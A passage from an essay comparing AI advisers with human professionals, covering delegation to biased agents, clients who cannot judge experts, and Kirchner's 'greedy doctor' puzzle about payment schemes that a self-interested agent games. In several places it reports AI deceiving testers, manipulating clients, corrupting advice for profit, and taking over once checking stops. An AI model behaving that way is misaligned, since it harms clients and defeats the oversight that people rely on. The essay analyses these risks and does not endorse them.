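In another example, the box holds −$5, $3 or $8, and Alice would always open it. Bob again learns one amount that isn't in the box, but he is equally likely to overvalue every amount by $4 or undervalue every amount by $3. The table shows what Alice would earn on average before paying Bob.

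| | Alice decides | Bob decides, with her aims | Bob decides, with his own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First box | $0 | $29.17 | $22.92 |
| Second box | $2.00 | $2.33 | $1.92 |

With the first box, Bob's knowledge is worth far more to Alice than his odd priorities cost her. She should happily pay him $10, though not the $50 that Herrmann and colleagues have her pay. With the second box, she was already doing well alone, so his knowledge adds only 33 cents, less than the 42 cents his bias costs her.

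This is a good argument for using an imperfect AI adviser on a particular kind of problem, but not for handing over every decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, handing every decision to an agent makes sense only if the client, on learning what the agent believes and wants, would come to share its preferences between any two actions. Clients of human professionals rarely need to meet that condition because they see a surgeon about an operation and someone else about their pension, whereas a general-purpose AI adviser can handle both.

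An adviser with better options may be worth having even if it chooses badly among them, but those options may include sophisticated ways of manipulating the client.

Alice also needs a reasonable idea of how biased Bob is. The paper suggests that people could learn whom to trust by trial and error, though less so as the stakes rise. With credence goods, trial and error may not work even when the stakes are low, because the client doesn't find out which decisions were good.

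Limited delegation may not stay limited either. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI companies plan to use AI more and more in their own safety work. Checking all of the AI's work slows them down, but if they stop checking, they give it the power to take over. A hospital would face a milder version of this choice, because a doctor who reviews every AI recommendation properly saves much less time.

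### Clients who don't know what to ask for

The researcher John Wentworth thinks the client's ignorance is the main obstacle to getting AI to do work that people couldn't do themselves. He illustrates this with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven perpendicular red lines, some of them in green ink. The order is impossible to fill, but a dishonest expert can sell the client something that looks right. In Wentworth's view, people need some expertise to tell an expert from a charlatan, and trial and error won't help them if they can't see that they have failed.

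Critics argued, like Leike, that checking is easier than producing, and added that non-experts work productively with experts all the time. Medicine offers a direct test, because doctors are sometimes patients. If Wentworth is right, they should get much better care than other patients. But the American military doctors whom Frakes and colleagues studied got only slightly better care than other officers, though physician mothers had fewer caesareans.

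Ordinary patients don't have to tell a surgeon from a charlatan, because other doctors have tested her, hired her and referred patients to her. That may be why their ignorance does them so little harm. According to Entrepreneur, Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, predicted that people will be the bosses of superintelligent AI and said he likes working with people smarter than himself. But LeCun is a leading AI scientist who can judge the people he hires.

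Cotra's version of the rich child, retold in Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022), is an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it and look after her. She has no trusted adult to ask, sees no CVs and can't check references, so she has to rely on an interview or work trial that she invents herself. Some applicants want to help her, and others only want her money. Hanson's twelve-year-old chooses among advisers whom other adults have trained, watched and occasionally imprisoned, and that difference matters much more than the children's ages.

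### A doctor who games every payment scheme

Perhaps the client could design a test that rewards honesty. Jan Kirchner tried to design one in *The Greedy Doctor Problem* (2021), about a rich patient with no medical knowledge and a doctor who cares only about money. If the patient pays for each illness found, the doctor will always report one, and if he pays for a clean bill of health, the doctor will always say he is healthy. A flat fee gives the doctor no reason to examine him.

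Consulting two doctors is only slightly better than consulting one. Suppose the patient is ill half the time. He pays one doctor only when both say he is healthy, and the other only when both say he is ill. If both tell the truth, each earns a fee half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if both guess. But they earn just as much if both report the opposite of what they find, or if both call him healthy one day and ill the next without examining him. Keeping them apart doesn't fully prevent this, because each can work out from the payments what the other said.

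Kirchner's last scheme adds a detective who sees the doctor's past diagnoses and tries to predict the next one. The doctor earns a fee only when the detective is wrong. In simulations, the doctor was a simple learning program that couldn't produce random numbers, so it learned to stay unpredictable by basing its diagnoses on the patient's real condition. But about half of the simulated doctors reported the opposite of the truth.

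The scheme would fail if illness were rarer, though Kirchner thought it would work in much the same way. If the patient is ill one time in ten, the detective can always predict "healthy", and an honest doctor earns a fee only one time in ten. A doctor who diagnoses by secretly tossing a coin earns a fee half the time, and the patient would then be paying for invented illnesses.

Readers suggested paying the doctor for each year the patient lives, but a doctor could exploit this by keeping the patient in a coma. Paying for how well the patient feels would reward the doctor for drugging him. One reader added that a greedy enough doctor will eventually make more by robbing the patient than by earning the fee.

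Real fee systems can be exploited in similar ways, as the lawyers and obstetricians showed, yet the professions still function. One reason is that many experts, like some of the sellers in the 2011 experiment, have scruples about taking all they could. Kirchner's puzzle is so hard because the doctor in it has no such scruples. Whether the puzzle describes AI advisers depends on what their training has made them care about.

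### How AI advisers differ from professionals

| | Professionals | Superhuman AI advisers | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Others in the field are as good | Better than every human | AI for accuracy, professionals for checking |
| Something to lose | Career, licence, colleagues' respect | The company's money and reputation | Professionals, but less than it seems |
| Motives | Familiar human ones | Whatever training produced | Unclear |
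| Independence | Many separate people | Many copies of one model | Professionals for avoiding disasters, AI for correcting faults |
| Testing | Rare and slow | Fast and repeatable | AI |

Greater skill could outweigh a fair amount of disloyalty. Suppose the owner of Microsoft's diagnostic system corrupted a quarter of its correct answers on the emergency cases to sell more treatment. Its accuracy would fall from 80 to 60 per cent, still well above the physicians' 47 per cent. But a patient can find a second doctor to catch the first one's corrupted answers, and the available substitutes for that second doctor are much weaker when the adviser is superhuman.

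In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its AI model to have, Askell and Carlsmith compare the model to experienced senior professionals, whom people trust to use their judgement. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues object in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* that people trust professionals partly because professionals can be sued, fired or stripped of their licences. AI models do differ from professionals in this way, but these threats seldom have much effect. Most American financial advisers, for example, stay in the industry after misconduct.

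An AI company also has more to lose from one lie than a doctor does. Askell and Carlsmith point out that their model talks to so many people that a single act of dishonesty could damage trust in it everywhere. This risk should discourage lies that somebody will eventually uncover, but it does little to discourage lies that are unlikely to be discovered, such as when a surgeon recommends an unnecessary operation and it goes well.

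Motives are harder to compare. An AI adviser has no debts and doesn't need sleep. As Feng and colleagues note, it needn't share a human adviser's self-interest, though this depends on how its makers build and govern it. But people have thousands of years of experience with human greed and guilt, and most experts feel at least some reluctance to leave a client's problem unsolved. GPT-5.1 showed little sign of this reluctance when it played the expert with no stated goal.

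Using one model for everybody changes the pattern of harm. Suppose 1,000 doctors treat ten patients each, and 1 per cent of the doctors are dangerous. They endanger 100 patients. If a single model treats all 10,000 patients and has a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the expected number endangered is still 100, but it comes from a 1 per cent chance of endangering everyone. Faults may also be harder to notice. If every surgeon had operated as Ian Paterson did, his incomplete mastectomies would have looked normal. Once someone finds a fault in a model, however, the company can correct every copy, which no medical board can do with doctors.

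The clearest advantage of AI advisers is that they are easier to test. Among the Zurich dentists, the finding about the patient's apparent wealth depended on eight visits. A tester could put one case to an AI adviser thousands of times, changing only the patient's income or who owns the recommended fund. Even a tester with no expertise in medicine or finance could detect many kinds of favouritism this way. The test wouldn't reveal a mistake that the model makes for everyone, and *High-level hopes for AI alignment* warns that sufficiently capable systems may deceive the people who test them.

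Retraining can also make an adviser's past record a less reliable guide. A patient can choose a surgeon with 20 years of good results, but a company may replace its model within months. Askell and Carlsmith observe that training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often changes it broadly. So a company that retrains its adviser to stop recommending one bad fund can't assume the rest of its advice is still as good.
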